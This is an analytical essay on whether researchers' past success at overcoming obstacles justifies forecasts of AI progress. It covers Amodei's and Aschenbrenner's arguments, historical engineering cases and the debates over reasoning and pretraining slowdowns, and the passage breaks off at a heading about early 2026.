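# Researchers' record of overcoming obstacles as grounds for predicting AI progress

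## The argument and the terms needed to follow it

Many predictions about artificial intelligence rest on researchers' record of overcoming obstacles. Critics have repeatedly named something that would stop AI systems from improving, and researchers have repeatedly found a way around it. The argument from past success is that researchers, who are able and well funded, will therefore get around today's obstacles too. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, as shown by tests or real work. An obstacle is anything that would stop or slow the growth of capabilities if nobody did anything about it. Someone who warned of an obstacle that researchers later removed may therefore have been right that it existed.

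### The argument in its holders' words

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a full version of the argument in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He went through the objections he had heard since entering the field ten years earlier. When he worked on speech recognition, people kept telling him that the necessary algorithms didn't exist yet. He credited Noam Chomsky with the argument that models could master syntax but not meaning. Later, people said that a model could write a coherent sentence but not a coherent paragraph. By 2024 they were saying that data was running out and that models could not reason. Amodei said that each time, either researchers had found a way around the obstacle or making the models bigger had overcome it.

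He acknowledged that "we have nothing but inductive inference" to show that the next two years will be like the last ten. He thought a shortage of data was a possible limit but said he would bet against it, as he would against most of the limits. He also said that models might stop improving at some point "for a reason we don't understand".

People who dread the conclusion have used the same reasoning. Conjecture's *AGI in sight* (2023) is a warning from an AI company that works on safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. The post lists what had arrived in five years, including capable agents, dependable image and speech models, and robots. It then reports no known obstacle expected to last more than six months "after efforts are invested to take it down". The six months begin when work on an obstacle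 begins, so the claim sets no date for a problem that nobody has yet attacked. The post also invited readers who knew of a major obstacle to say so without saying which one, so the claim meets few public counterexamples. It later states that no one knows how to predict AI capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with a six-month bound.

In the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) applied the argument to a shortage of training text, which the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* calls the data wall. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Common Crawl, a huge copy of the public web, held about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text adds almost nothing after about 16 passes. Without a new idea, Aschenbrenner wrote, progress would level off however much the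 companies spent. He still expected them to overcome the shortage, because deep learning had managed to "crash through every supposed wall over the last decade". He wrote that "my base case is that it will be similar here", but conceded "a very real chance" of a stall.

Aschenbrenner also had some direct reasons to expect progress. A person learns from a hard mathematics textbook by reading slowly, trying the exercises and failing at some of them, whereas a model in training skims it once, so it seemed that models could learn more from the same pages. But the companies were keeping their results secret, and he could report only rumours of what they were trying, so his argument had to rely a good deal on researchers' record of overcoming past obstacles.

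### How a model is made, and where the process could stick

A current model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that when the network processes an example and makes a mistake, an algorithm changes the weights to make such mistakes smaller. This way of learning, in which nobody writes the rules by hand, is called deep learning. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or use the model.

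Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a large body of text or other data. Researchers score the result by log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over unseen text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69, and one that always gives it a quarter scores 1.39, so lower is better. Scaling means improving models by using more compute, more data and larger networks together. In his talk with Fridman, Amodei compared it to a chemical reaction that stops when one ingredient runs out, so a shortage of text could hold up pretraining even at a company with enough chips.

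Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. A program can easily mark a mathematics answer or run a piece of code, but a plan for a mission to Mars is much harder to mark. A reasoning model has learned, largely by this method, to work through a problem in writing before it answers, which takes extra compute each time it answers a question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came mostly from bigger pretraining runs, while recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from compute at the time of use.

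Obstacles to AI progress can take several forms. Developers may run short of text, money or chips. Rewards may be unavailable for the tasks that matter, or skills learned on rewarded tasks may not carry over to others. The cause may also be an ordinary technical fault, as when Amodei recalled training that seemed to be levelling off because of numerical instability, until someone found the right fix. Or the whole process may lack something. Critics say it lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning lasting lessons from experience after training has ended.

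### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Researchers have repeatedly overcome obstacles that were supposed to block AI.
2. Researchers' skill and resources are as adequate to the remaining difficulty as they were to the difficulty of the past.
3. The remaining obstacles are like the past ones in the respects that matter.

Conclusion: researchers will probably overcome the remaining obstacles too.

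People who make this argument write mostly about the record of success and tend to treat it as obvious that researchers have enough skill and resources. Conjecture asks whether any problem is left that the big companies could not overcome with their resources, and Aschenbrenner expects them to put billions of dollars and their smartest people to work on the data wall. But premise 2 compares skill and resources with the difficulty of the problems ahead, so a laboratory with ten times the budget is worse placed than before if the next problem is a hundred times as hard.

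Premise 3 is often left unstated. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a discussion of why people expect AGI soon, describes the case as an enthymeme, an argument with a premise left out, but has trouble stating that premise. One candidate is that AI has succeeded at tasks that require more and more novelty and that this trend will continue.

The wording is hard to settle because it depends on how researchers overcame past obstacles, and Amodei gives two different explanations. If bigger models resolved most of the old objections, the record is mainly evidence about scale, and only weak evidence about an obstacle that scale does not affect. If people had to invent something new each time, the record is evidence about inventiveness, which could apply more widely, although past inventions do not guarantee that people can solve the next problem. Someone who knows the cause of a present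 obstacle can at least ask which group of past cases it belongs to. If nobody can state the cause, as with the unexplained halt that Amodei allowed for, there is very little to compare.

Even with all three premises granted, the conclusion is only probable. It also contains no date.

### Continuation, pace and milestones

People draw three predictions from the argument. A continuation forecast is that capabilities will keep improving, with no level or date specified. A pace forecast is that they will keep improving at least as fast as they are now. A milestone forecast is that AI will reach a specified level by a specified date.

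The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a continuation forecast when it expects sustained investment to bring further progress through 2030. It leaves open which new capabilities will appear and whether present shortcomings will go away. This forecast needs relatively little support, because it requires researchers to overcome or work around only some obstacles. For example, current systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data and have trouble with unfamiliar interfaces. The forecast could still come true if these problems lasted for years while the systems improved at programming.

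For a pace forecast, take Aschenbrenner's expectation that the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, would bring a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4. Here the rate at which the inputs grow becomes critical. In early 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei about scaling in reinforcement learning. Amodei answered that results on contest mathematics and on a wide variety of other tasks rise log-linearly with the length of training. In simplified form:

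score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(training compute)

Every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same amount, *b*. If compute grows tenfold every two years, the score rises by 0.5*b* a year. If growth slows to a doubling every two years, the score still rises, but by only 0.15*b* a year. In that case the continuation forecast is right but the pace forecast is wrong, although no new scientific obstacle has appeared. Better algorithms can make up some of the difference, and Aschenbrenner expected them to contribute about as much growth as the hardware. But the hardware is expensive. Amodei told Fridman in 2024 that the leading companies were operating at a scale of roughly $1 billion, might pass $10 billion in 2026, and had ambitions to build $100 billion clusters by 2027. Researchers' record of solving technical problems is little evidence that anyone will pay for hardware on that scale.

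Even more has to go right for a milestone forecast to come true. Aschenbrenner found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. For that to happen, every obstacle that keeps a model from doing the job has to be overcome by 2027. If there were four such obstacles, each with an independent 90% chance of being overcome in time, the chance of overcoming all four would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

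Amodei gave different odds for two deadlines, although the obstacles and the people working on them were the same in both estimates. He told Patel he was 90% confident of getting within ten years to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies. Later in the conversation he raised that to 95% or 99%. He said it was a hunch that it would take only one to three years, "more like a 50/50 thing".

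### The difference from extending a trend line

Aschenbrenner also wrote that his forecast required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". This is a different argument, which extrapolates the trend in a measured quantity, such as the compute used for the largest models or their scores on a test. It assumes only that whatever has produced the trend will continue to do so, and it requires no claim about specific obstacles or who will solve them.

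Different evidence counts against the extrapolation and the argument from past success. A slowdown in the trend weakens the extrapolation even if nobody can explain it. The argument from past success can weaken while the trend holds, if researchers meet a problem unlike any they have solved. The data wall is a case where the extrapolation is not enough and the argument from past success is needed. The trends in Aschenbrenner's graphs had depended on a supply of fresh text and were no reason to expect more of it, so he stopped counting orders of magnitude and appealed to what the companies' researchers had done before. The two arguments are not fully independent evidence, since the trend held partly because researchers kept overcoming obstacles.

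In his 2026 essays, Amodei relied more on the trend line than on the list of refuted objections. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he described "a smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities while the public swung between excitement and talk of a wall. He wrote that the increase was "not certain" to continue but had a decade-long record. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought that one or two more years of the same scaling laws would probably be enough to produce the country of geniuses.

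In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to build their successors, and he called on the industry to slow down. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes AI surpassing people "in domain after domain" and proposes legal speed limits on its development. If he is right about the cause, the skill and resources in premise 2 now include the models, and the record of what human researchers achieved unaided is a less direct guide to future progress. A forecast of AI's pace could also fail because companies and governments decide to slow development, as he proposes, whether or not researchers can solve the remaining problems.

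## Kinds of obstacle, and what it means to understand one

Predicting AI progress from researchers' past success assumes that the remaining obstacles resemble the past ones. Checking that assumption requires a way to sort obstacles. Most fall into six kinds, which differ in what a forecaster can say about an obstacle before anyone has overcome it.

### Six kinds

The mildest kind of obstacle has a known remedy, and researchers only need to do the work of applying it. When the British engineer Frank Whittle tested his early jet engines, the combustion chambers overheated and soot clogged the fuel vaporizers. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, counts these among the problems that engineers can solve by extending standard methods.

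Sometimes people know the cause of a problem but have several possible remedies and can't tell which will work. To build an atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project had to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical. As Arthur recounts, scientists proposed spinning the uranium in centrifuges, deflecting it with electromagnets, pushing it as a gas through a porous barrier, or using a temperature difference in a liquid to draw off the lighter atoms. Each method had supporters and sceptics, and a combination of them eventually worked. A forecaster at the start could have thought success likely without knowing which method would work.

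A third kind of obstacle has an unknown cause. In 1938 engineers at Langley, a laboratory of the US government's National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, tested a new type of air compressor. It stalled and its blades broke up. Eastman Jacobs, one of its designers, blamed an inherent structural weakness and abandoned the project. He was wrong, according to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter of a history of the laboratory. Colleagues kept refining the design, and their reports seem to have later persuaded American manufacturers to prefer that type of compressor for jet engines.

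Other obstacles appear only after people have removed earlier ones. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, gives driverless cars and cancer treatment as examples. In cancer treatment, researchers first needed drugs that could attack cancer cells. Then they found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, and realised that cancer was many diseases. They also had to get drugs inside solid tumours and stop tumours from mutating to evade them. Robert Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, compares this kind of barrier to a chasm in a plain that looks flat, which a traveller sees only from close up.

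A shortage of money, electrical power or chips is another kind of obstacle, because ingenuity can ease it but not eliminate it. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed for a training run, a company can do twice as many runs on the same chips. To double the number again, the company needs another such algorithm or more chips.

Finally, physics or mathematics may set a limit. Suppose a program sorts ten items by comparing two at a time. Ten items can be in 3,628,800 different orders, but 21 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2²¹, or 2,097,152, of them. Every program of this type therefore needs at least 22 comparisons for some orders. This limit applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. If the items are the numbers 1 to 10, a program can put each one straight into its numbered place without any comparisons.

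People who cite a limit therefore have to show that its conditions hold. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards calculated that a jet engine would burn four times as much fuel as a conventional engine of equal thrust, and he saw "no prospect whatsoever" of its becoming practical. He had assumed that aircraft turbines would have to be as large and heavy as industrial ones. *Exploring Unknown Technology* attributes his error to this and other assumptions, and finds no fault with the analysis he based on them.

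### A test of understanding

An obstacle counts as poorly understood when researchers cannot state its cause, or its possible remedies, well enough to estimate the work needed. Four questions help to judge this:

1. Can researchers state the cause?
2. Can they measure partial progress?
3. Can they name a remedy that works at small scale?
4. Can they put a bound on the effort?

A stated cause should let researchers predict what will make the problem better or worse. Otherwise it may be a guess, as Jacobs's was. Sometimes the problem doesn't exist. Gary Starkweather, who developed the laser printer, faced a belief that intense laser light would wear out the light-sensitive coating on the copier drum. According to Arthur, he ran extensive tests and found that the belief was false.

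Partial progress may be measurable long before it is useful. To make steel in bulk from pig iron, nineteenth-century ironmakers needed temperatures above about 1,540°C. Ayres points out that going from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was worth little to industry, while going from 1,500°C to 1,550°C was worth an enormous amount. Anyone measuring furnace temperatures could have followed this progress, most of which did not show up in the tonnes of steel produced.

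A remedy that works at small scale is good evidence that a solution exists, but weaker evidence about when it will be ready. In 1928, Alexander Fleming saw a mould stop bacteria from growing in a culture. Usable penicillin took another 13 years, because other scientists had to isolate, purify and stabilise the active substance, show that it cured infections, and work out how to produce it.

The uranium project shows what it means to bound the effort. In the porous-barrier method, each stage could raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of only 1.0043, even under ideal conditions. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, a ratio of roughly 0.007. Uranium that is 90% uranium-235, suitable for a bomb, has a ratio of 9. The number of stages needed is therefore at least

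*n* = ln(9 ÷ 0.007) ÷ ln(1.0043) ≈ 1,670

Physicists could make this estimate before anyone had built a plant. But it is only a minimum, and a forecast with a date needs a maximum. They also could not have predicted from the calculation that the uranium gas would corrode the seals in the pumps and pipes, a problem that came up at the pilot stage and required seals made of a new plastic, Teflon.

Two invented cases illustrate the test. In the easy one, a company's model reads invoices well but fails on pages scanned sideways. The engineers discover that all its training pages were upright. When they turn upright pages sideways, accuracy falls from 98% to 60%, so they can reproduce the failure and check any improvement in an afternoon. Retraining a small copy of the model on 5,000 sideways pages raises accuracy to 95%. They expect to need at most two weeks to do the same with the full model,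 so the answer to all four questions is yes.

In the hard case, an AI system runs research projects well for a month, and then its choice of experiments gets steadily worse. Its developers suspect that errors are building up in its notes, or that it sticks too long with early ideas, but they can't think of an experiment that would show which. The fault doesn't appear in shorter projects, so they can't try out remedies on a small version of the problem. Measuring progress is also slow. If 30% of projects succeed now and a change would raise that to 40%, the developers would need about 350 projects with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One developer guesses that a solution will take six months, another guesses ten years, and neither has evidence that would persuade the other.

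The test measures how well anyone can estimate the work, not how hard it is. Mathematicians understand the sorting limit completely, and no program that relies on comparisons will beat it. But the developers in the hard case might happen to fix the fault next week while changing something unrelated. The test also covers only obstacles that somebody has noticed. Even a team that understands every problem on its list can't bound the time to its goal if solving those problems will expose new ones.

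### Reverse salients and presumptive anomalies

Historians of technology have studied why engineers overcome so many obstacles. Thomas Hughes used the term *reverse salient* for a part of a technical system that has fallen behind the rest and holds the whole system back, like a lagging stretch of an advancing front line. His example in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991) is the ship's compass. During the nineteenth century shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, so the magnetic compass responded to the ship's own magnetism as well as the earth's. As guns gained range, flawed compass readings also caused larger firing errors. Elmer Sperry and other inventors concentrated on the problem, funded by an arms race, and had introduced the gyrocompass by the eve of the First World War.

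On this account, engineers overcome obstacles partly because a lagging part is easy to notice and the rest of the system benefits as soon as it is fixed. This would explain why past success might predict future success, and it fits Conjecture's claim that AI obstacles are overcome soon after people start working on them. But shipbuilders had created the compass problem themselves by improving other parts of the ship. Hughes concluded that deliberate changes to some components often cause unintended faults in others, which gives inventors new problems to solve for as long as the improvements continue. A long run of solved problems therefore does not necessarily mean that fewer remain.

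Engineers can't always fix the lagging part, either. Early in the twentieth century, London had 65 electrical utilities and 49 types of supply system, and its electricity cost more than Chicago's. Hughes found that Britain's physics, engineering courses and power stations compared well with those abroad. He traced the lag to laws, dating from 1882 onwards, that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of local governments.

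Edward Constant studied the turbojet, which engineers began to develop before the existing technology had failed. He called this a *presumptive anomaly*, a situation in which scientific theory indicates that a technology that works now will fail or perform badly under future conditions, or that a radically different one would do much better. Aircraft piston engines were still improving fast, with power rising from under 350 horsepower to over 3,500 between 1925 and 1945, according to Cyrus Meher-Homji's *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery*. But aircraft could fly faster in the thin air at high altitude, where piston engines struggled to draw in enough oxygen and propellers had less to push against. Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany saw that high-speed flight would need something other than a propeller.

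Whittle could also say how much compressors had to improve. Meher-Homji reports that Whittle's engine needed a compressor that raised air pressure by a factor of 4, when existing ones raised it by a factor of 2.5, and that compressor efficiency had to rise from 65% to 80%. An aircraft with von Ohain's engine made the first jet flight in August 1939.

A presumptive anomaly gives people a cause to work on and time to do so before progress stops. The rising power of piston engines would have given them no warning. Skill and resources were not enough either. Langley's researchers excelled in aerodynamics, the field from which the turbojet's pioneers came, and still missed the problem. *Exploring Unknown Technology* recounts that they had accepted Buckingham's conclusion, and that flight at 500 miles per hour seemed less pressing in the early 1930s because airlines were still trying to fly reliably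 at 100 to 200.

The data wall is a presumptive anomaly in AI because Aschenbrenner could foresee the shortage of text. The unexplained halt that Amodei allowed for would happen without warning.

### The existence proof from human brains

Another argument for optimism doesn't depend on researchers' record. Human brains are physical objects that can reason, learn languages and do scientific research, so the laws of physics allow a physical object to do these things. Unless these abilities depend on some property that only living tissue has, a machine could have them too. Even if they do, engineers might in principle build something with that property.

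The existence proof shows that physics and mathematics allow any ability people already have. A proof that no system can learn a language from 100 million words must contain a mistake or rest on a condition that doesn't always hold, because children learn to speak fluently from fewer. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought doesn't inherently require the output of a power station.

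The human brain proves only that human-level ability is possible, and no single brain has ever matched Amodei's "country of geniuses". There is little reason to think that human ability is a general ceiling, but that conclusion rests on separate evidence. A large group of specialists comes closer than one person does, and chess programs already play better than any person.

Knowing that something is possible also leaves open how to do it. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but people still had to find their own way of doing it. Arthur lists what the Wright brothers needed: control and stability, wing sections with good lift, a light engine and an efficient propeller. The engine and propeller had no counterpart in a bird. Similarly, the Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, but it confines its fuel by gravity, which takes more mass than any engineer could assemble.

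The existence of the human brain also doesn't show how much effort a machine will need to match it. A child learns from little text, but the child's brain has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Researchers might find a substitute for that history that takes little compute, or they might need a great deal of compute to make up for it. It is also unclear whether present training methods can reach human level at a price anyone will pay. When the cause of an obstacle is unknown, the brain is evidence that some solution is possible, but not of what it is or when anyone will find it.

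### Whether an unsolved problem has a schedule

Critics of short timelines object that solving an open scientific problem can't be scheduled. A builder can say when a house will be ready because builders have put up similar houses before, but researchers who lack a crucial idea would need to know a good deal about it to estimate when they will have it. More money buys more attempts, but the wait also depends on how often attempts succeed. A laboratory that makes 100 independent attempts a year will wait a year on average if one attempt in 100 succeeds, and a century if one in 10,000 does. Before the first success, the laboratory may have little idea which success rate is closer to the truth.

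Ayres thought that scientists and engineers could do somewhat better than this, because inventions tend to arrive once the supporting technology is ready. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, working in different cities, filed papers claiming the telephone on the same day in 1876. Someone who watches the prerequisites may therefore be able to estimate roughly when an invention will arrive. But the prerequisites can be slow to arrive and can come from another field. Seventeenth-century scientists knew that accurate navigation required a clock that would keep time on a moving ship, but they had no way to predict when one could be built. The spring steel for it was hard to make until the 1740s.

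The lack of a schedule doesn't mean the wait will be long. In 1987 Ayres wrote that progress in computer chess had slowed and that nobody was still predicting when machines would catch up with the best players. Ten years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Critics who conclude that human-level AI is decades away need further evidence, as do people who expect it within two years.

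Those who expect faster progress also reply that people often get around an obstacle without solving it. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would have to master thinking in order to play chess. *The AI Progress Paradox* recounts that programmers got good play from methods that had very little to do with general intelligence, mainly searching through possible moves. The gyrocompass got around the ship's magnetism by using the earth's rotation. Starkweather's printer swept its laser beam across the drum with a many-sided mirror, whose faces had to be aligned to within 1/600 of a degree. Machining them that precisely cost too much, so he added a lens that made small misalignments harmless.

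Having several ways around an obstacle can greatly improve the odds of overcoming it. If a laboratory has five approaches, each with a 20% chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five depend on the same unknown factor, the chance may be no better than 20%. Researchers who know the cause of an obstacle can often tell whether their approaches are independent, but when the cause is unknown, approaches that look different may all fail for the same reason.

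Avoiding obstacles helps forecasts that progress will continue more than forecasts that AI will reach a particular milestone. Deep Blue won at chess without bringing machines much closer to general reasoning. A series of successes like that is enough for the first kind of forecast, but the second can fail because AI lacks a single ability that has no substitute.

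## Past claims that AI progress would stall, and what happened

The evidence for premise 1, that researchers have repeatedly overcome obstacles that were supposed to block AI, is usually a list like Amodei's of refuted objections. In most of these objections, critics described, usually accurately, something that the models of the time could not do. They then predicted that models of the same kind would never do it, or that progress would stop there. These predictions have often been wrong, but for different reasons.

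### Meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, is the best-known statement of the objection about meaning. Bender and Koller argued that a system that learns only from text has no way to work out what the words refer to. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two people send each other. It can pass for one of them in small talk. But when a bear attacks the other person, and they ask how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it knows nothing of bears or sticks. Bender and Koller also reported that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and they expected that no pure language model could, which was an easier claim to check.

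GPT-3, a pure language model that appeared the same year, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many weights. That increase in scale was enough for it to do simple addition. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that, after a few worked examples, it got every two-digit addition in their test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones.

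Common sense took longer. A standard test used sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asked what "it" refers to. The answer changes if "big" becomes "small". The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right. By 2019 pretrained models were getting about 90%. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting accidental patterns in the questions, so for *WinoGrande* (2019) they collected 44,000 new questions and filtered out the easiest to guess. The best model then scored 79%, against 94% for people. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. A forecast of capabilities doesn't depend on whether a machine that gives the right answers understands them, which philosophers still dispute.

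### Long texts

Brown and colleagues themselves reported that GPT-3 lost coherence over long passages and contradicted itself. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that the method made such failures inevitable. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still acceptable is

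*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.001, *P* is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a wrong token. Suppose a model makes an average of ten mistakes in 10,000 tokens but corrects 99% of them. The effective value of *e* falls to 0.00001, and the chance of an acceptable answer rises to about 90%. Reasoning models do correct their own mistakes, and they often write thousands of tokens before answering.

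LeCun also said that models of this type could not be made factual, and he has been partly right. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a test in which the company removed the images from a set of questions about charts. Its model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI had greatly reduced the problem but not eliminated it, while its models had improved at nearly everything else.

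Long texts were also a problem for the hardware. A standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at once, while GPT-4 Turbo, in late 2023, could take in 128,000, which needs roughly 4,000 times as many comparisons with the standard method. Engineers made these lengths practical partly with techniques like FlashAttention, which does the same calculation but moves much less data in and out of the chip's slower memory.

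Work of this kind makes it harder to separate Amodei's two explanations, bigger models and new ideas. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much better data and better recipes for building models had each contributed. They chose one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

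But Patel and Han think the smaller figure understates what model research achieved. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and some calculations become too slow to finish. Much of the research went into removing these limits so that companies could use more compute at all. Patel and Han's own experiments were too small to run into most of these limits. When people credit scaling with solving a problem, researchers had often solved a series of less famous problems first.

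### Reasoning

In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, which tested language models on arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. Adding irrelevant sentences to the problems cut one small model's accuracy by about 65% and GPT-4o's by about a third. In a problem about counting kiwi fruit, for example, the researchers mentioned that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models could not really reason and were reproducing steps they had seen in training.

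One of the models they tested was an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and its accuracy fell by less than a fifth. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek provided a cleaner comparison by applying reinforcement learning alone to a pretrained model. The model's score on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Pretraining was identical before and after, so the gain came from a new method. By August 2025, according to OpenAI, GPT-5 scored 94.6% on that year's AIME without tools.

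In 2026, AI models solved problems for which nobody had solutions that the models could have memorised. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss these results in the way they could dismiss results on competition problems, by saying that the problems resemble one another and the models had memorised the tricks. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model from the same pretraining run. The Swedish news site Techkoll (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement in December that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional shape that can be continuously deformed into a sphere is also equivalent to the ordinary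 sphere by the stricter standards of calculus.

The claim that "models cannot reason" is now false as a description of their capabilities. A narrower version is still worth discussing, because programs can grade mathematics more easily than most subjects.

### The pretraining slowdown

The claim that pretraining was reaching its limits came partly from people who had built the models. In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would "unquestionably end". He said that compute was still growing, but there was only one internet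 to train on.

Sutskever was predicting the end of one method, and in the same talk he named possible successors, including synthetic data, agents and using more compute when a model runs. Others drew a broader conclusion. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had written in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, took the November reports as confirmation that large language models had reached diminishing returns.

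OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. In *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among the people who built the model, one of them explains that each whole number in the name stood for a hundredfold increase, so half a step would be about tenfold. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the research group Epoch AI's index, about nine points more than the first version of GPT-4o. But o1 had scored 142 two months earlier, and even o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, had scored 141.

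Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one number, scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Between OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and its GPT-4o in May 2024, the score rose by 2.5 points in 14 months, which is well within the margin of error. But it rose by almost 24 points in the next 19 months, to GPT-5.2.

For the industry as a whole, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had been rising almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the change in April 2024. The exact month shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it is five months before the first reasoning model came out. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long people need for them. That measure also sped up, by 40% from October 2024. "Twice as fast" shouldn't be read too literally,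 because the size of a point on Epoch's index depends on the statistical model behind it, and METR found a smaller increase.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. Epoch also warned that the finding might not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

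The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, noticed that the industry's acceleration that year came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, each company sped up once, when it adopted the method, and the pace at the frontier changed as one company overtook the other. On that reading, researchers got around the pretraining slowdown with one invention that spread, and a second company's success with it is weak evidence that another invention is coming.

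### OpenAI's loss figures

Until 22 November 2026, outsiders could only guess how badly pretraining had stalled. That day, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper reported that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models after pretraining was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that it fell below 0.8 in 2026.

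These differences are larger than they look because log-perplexity is an average of logarithms. A model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37% at a log-perplexity of 0.99, 40% at 0.91, and 45% at 0.80. Pachocki prefers to think of prediction as compression, because a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. A million tokens would compress to about 179 kilobytes with GPT-3.5, and to 144 kilobytes with a model at a log-perplexity of 0.80.

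Some evidence links compression to ability. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) cites experiments in which the models that compressed text best also tended to do best on tests of knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI also chose good test material, its own private codebase, which models could not have memorised from the web. The people quoted in *GPT 4.5* called it the best held-out text they had.

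But log-perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge.

Raschka reads OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining never levelled off. That may be true of the industry, but OpenAI's own numbers support it less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 did better, but it was a much larger model, and OpenAI didn't reach that level again until GPT-5.5 in 2026. The reports of late 2024 were therefore largely right about OpenAI, whose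 pretraining stayed at roughly the same level for another year.

### The break in early 2026

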